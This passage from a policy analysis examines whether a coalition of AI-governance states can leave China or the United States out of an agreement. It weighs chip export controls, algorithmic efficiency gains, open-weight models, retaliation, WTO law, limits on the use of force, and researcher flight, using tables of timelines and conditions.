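The American rule of November 2026 is meant to stop this renting. It requires a licence for chips that will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia will require customers to install software that tracks where its products are. The company had earlier given the government an incomplete account of what it sold to Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation for smuggling, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026).

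After four years of these controls, estimates still put Chinese developers only six to eight months behind. Opponents can take this as proof that denying chips doesn't work. Supporters can reply that the gap might otherwise have closed, and that Washington has never applied strict controls for long. The record doesn't settle the question, because nobody can observe what China would have done with unlimited chips.

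The American experience shows how much effort it takes to deny chips to a large, rich outsider. A coalition led by the United States and China would face much weaker outsiders, and Chinese inspectors would help look for smuggled chips, whereas now Chinese companies buy them. The American experience is a more direct warning for any coalition that leaves China out.

### How long a chip advantage lasts

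Even perfect control of chips protects only temporarily if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use. They add that progress is sometimes much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own.

Suppose that building a dangerous system today takes 100 times as much computing power as an outsider has. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year and the outsider's stock of chips stays the same, the outsider can build the system after *t* years, where *r* to the power *t* equals 100. The table uses the threefold estimate and a more pessimistic assumption of a sixfold fall.

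| Outsider's stock of chips | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by a fifth each year | 5.3 years | 2.9 years |
| Stays the same | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Doubles each year | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |

If members need three years to notice a project and stop it, they are safe only in the top two rows of the threefold column. If their advantage were tenfold instead of hundredfold, every figure in the table would halve. The United States has only about five times as much computing power as China. If a dangerous system needed all the computing power the United States has now, China could build it without adding any chips after about 18 months at the threefold rate, or 11 months at the sixfold rate.

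Restricting research as well as training would lengthen these times. If it slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, an outsider with a constant stock would need about 11 years. But members cannot restrict research in a country that has not joined, so this works only if most of the progress comes from members' own laboratories.

The same trend weakens any fixed threshold. In two years, the 750 chips allowed under the November rule could do work that takes 6,750 chips today, or 27,000 at the sixfold rate. Each time the members lowered their limits, they would have to inspect more data centres, including smaller ones.

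The example leaves out open-weight models, which an outsider can download. Since January 2026, the best of these have been four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An outsider could improve such a model with far less computing power than it would need to train one from scratch.

Four months may be too low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap nearly twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It warns, however, that some companies hosting open models may run degraded versions, which would exaggerate the difference. Even if the true lag is eight months, a coalition that stopped at today's frontier should expect outsiders to come close to it within a year.

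### Retaliation and dependence

Washington or Beijing could break up a hostile coalition by pressing its weakest members one at a time. Brookings expects the United States to react even if middle powers make only a modest effort to become less dependent. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips and cloud services, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security ties to discourage participation. Brookings notes that Washington's draft warning to members of Pax Silica covers "duplicative initiatives", a phrase broad enough to include projects that have nothing to do with China.

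Supporters of the middle-power agreement reply that penalties fixed in advance take effect for all members at once, so a superpower has no obvious member to blame. They also suggest heavy penalties for any member that defects. This might backfire, because a government that expects American pressure could decide it is safer never to join. Their best answer is that a government convinced that superintelligence would end its independence, or worse, will not leave the agreement in exchange for a trade deal. That may be true of a few governments, but it is a lot to expect of every member for years.

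Members also depend on the countries they would be punishing. Japan's Noetra project, which aims to build national models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, designing software that can move between suppliers, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. These measures would help a country survive a cut-off, but Brookings acknowledges that they would not close the gap in computing power. The open-weight fallback would often be a Chinese model. A coalition that hopes to penalize both superpowers would first need several years to prepare.

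Enforcement can also hurt countries that are not its target. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* ("US takes aim at South-East Asian data centres"; 박, 2026) quotes a former Malaysian deputy trade minister who expects the November rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region, with Malaysia hit hardest. Malaysia might reasonably ask for compensation before helping to enforce an agreement made by others.

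### Trade law and the use of force

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning imports or treating one trading partner worse than another. The rules include an exception for national security in an "emergency in international relations", but a WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency existed, and a foreign training run might not qualify as one.

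A dispute over shrimp is a better model. The United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. In 2001 they accepted a more flexible version, after the United States had seriously tried to negotiate. An AI coalition would therefore have a stronger legal case if it applied the same tests to every seller, accepted equivalent safeguards and kept offering outsiders a way to join.

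The WTO's appeals body has not worked since 2019, so a country that loses a case can avoid a binding ruling by appealing. The coalition would therefore have less to fear from a lawsuit, but its members would also have little legal protection if a superpower retaliated unlawfully.

The limits on force are stricter. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is not an attack in the ordinary sense, and the members of a treaty can't change an outsider's rights by agreeing to call it one. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

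Supporters can answer that the Charter's drafters did not foresee a technology that might kill everyone before any attack took place. This is an argument for changing the law or for asking the Security Council to act. A coalition led by the United States and China could hope for the Council's approval if Britain, France and Russia did not use their vetoes. The middle powers could not hope for approval to act against either superpower, because that superpower would veto it. They would have only their own judgement to support their claim of self-defence, and attacking a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

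### When pressure speeds up the race

An outsider that expects to lose its supply of chips has a reason to buy as many as it can, build its own factories and hurry. Chinese experts in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) say that American controls are accelerating China's development of alternatives. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says much the same. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, his strongest argument is that keeping Nvidia out gives the Chinese chip maker Huawei a protected home market. The experts have an interest in discouraging the controls, and so does Huang, who wants to sell chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are more convincing evidence, because they show that it will accept a shortage now to become independent later.

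MIRI replies that advanced chips are so hard to make that an isolated country could not catch up soon. This is plausible for most countries and for the next few years. But a country cut off for long enough will eventually build its own chip industry, and the penalty will stop working, so members should treat control of chips as a way to gain time for negotiations. They also need to give the outsider a way to end the penalty, because the penalty can't deter a country from racing to develop AI if that country expects to be isolated whatever it does.

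### Companies outside the agreement

A company that wants to escape a member state's laws has to move abroad. The Chinese start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. However, it relied mostly on other companies' models and had no large data centres to move. A frontier developer would need tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a government willing to host it despite the penalties.

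Export rules can make such a move less attractive. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if they report their shipments. An American developer that moved its headquarters to Malaysia would lose that exemption. An agreement could extend this principle by limiting chip supplies to companies whose home governments are parties to it.

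Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so a few hundred departures could matter. MIRI would deter researchers from leaving by threatening them with arrest. Critics will object that a ban on teaching or publishing would seriously limit academic freedom, and many democracies would struggle to pass one. Paying researchers to do other work is easier to defend, though an outsider could outbid the members for the few people it needs most.

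Releasing a model's weights is harder to deal with because no later penalty can take them back. Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. In October it also reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Members could require cloud companies and download sites to refuse dangerous models, which would reduce their use but not end it. They would do better to persuade the countries where open-weight developers are based to stop the release of the most dangerous models. For the leading open-weight developers, that means talking to China.

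An agreement's members can more easily regulate a foreign developer that wants paying customers, because they can apply their own tests to every service sold in their markets. Customers who lose a cheaper product because of those tests will lobby against them. A ban on a downloadable model is much harder to enforce, because companies in member countries can run the model on their own computers and regulators may never find out.

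### When leaving a party out is workable

| Members can leave a party out if | Signs that this is failing |
|---|---|
| It needs longer to build a dangerous system than they need to notice and stop it | It releases a model that they had not expected for years |
| They control something it needs and cannot soon replace | Its own factories supply more of its chips, or smuggled chips get cheaper |
| They can find its large data centres and the computing power it rents | Chip makers cannot account for their sales, or one small country orders far more chips than it could use |
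| Each of them can bear the retaliation | Members ask for exemptions or quietly license sales to it |
| It can end the penalties by complying | It stops negotiating and plans for permanent isolation |
| Its companies cannot easily hire members' researchers or supply their customers | Researchers leave, and members' companies switch to its models |

The time needed to build a dangerous system matters most, because a party only months away can finish before any penalty takes effect. A country with few chips and no frontier developer would probably meet all six conditions for a training limit lasting two or three years. Neither China nor the United States meets the time condition. Members should review the conditions at least once a year, since each improvement in algorithms shortens the time they have. If several signs of failure appear together, members should offer the outsider new terms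 while it still needs something they control.
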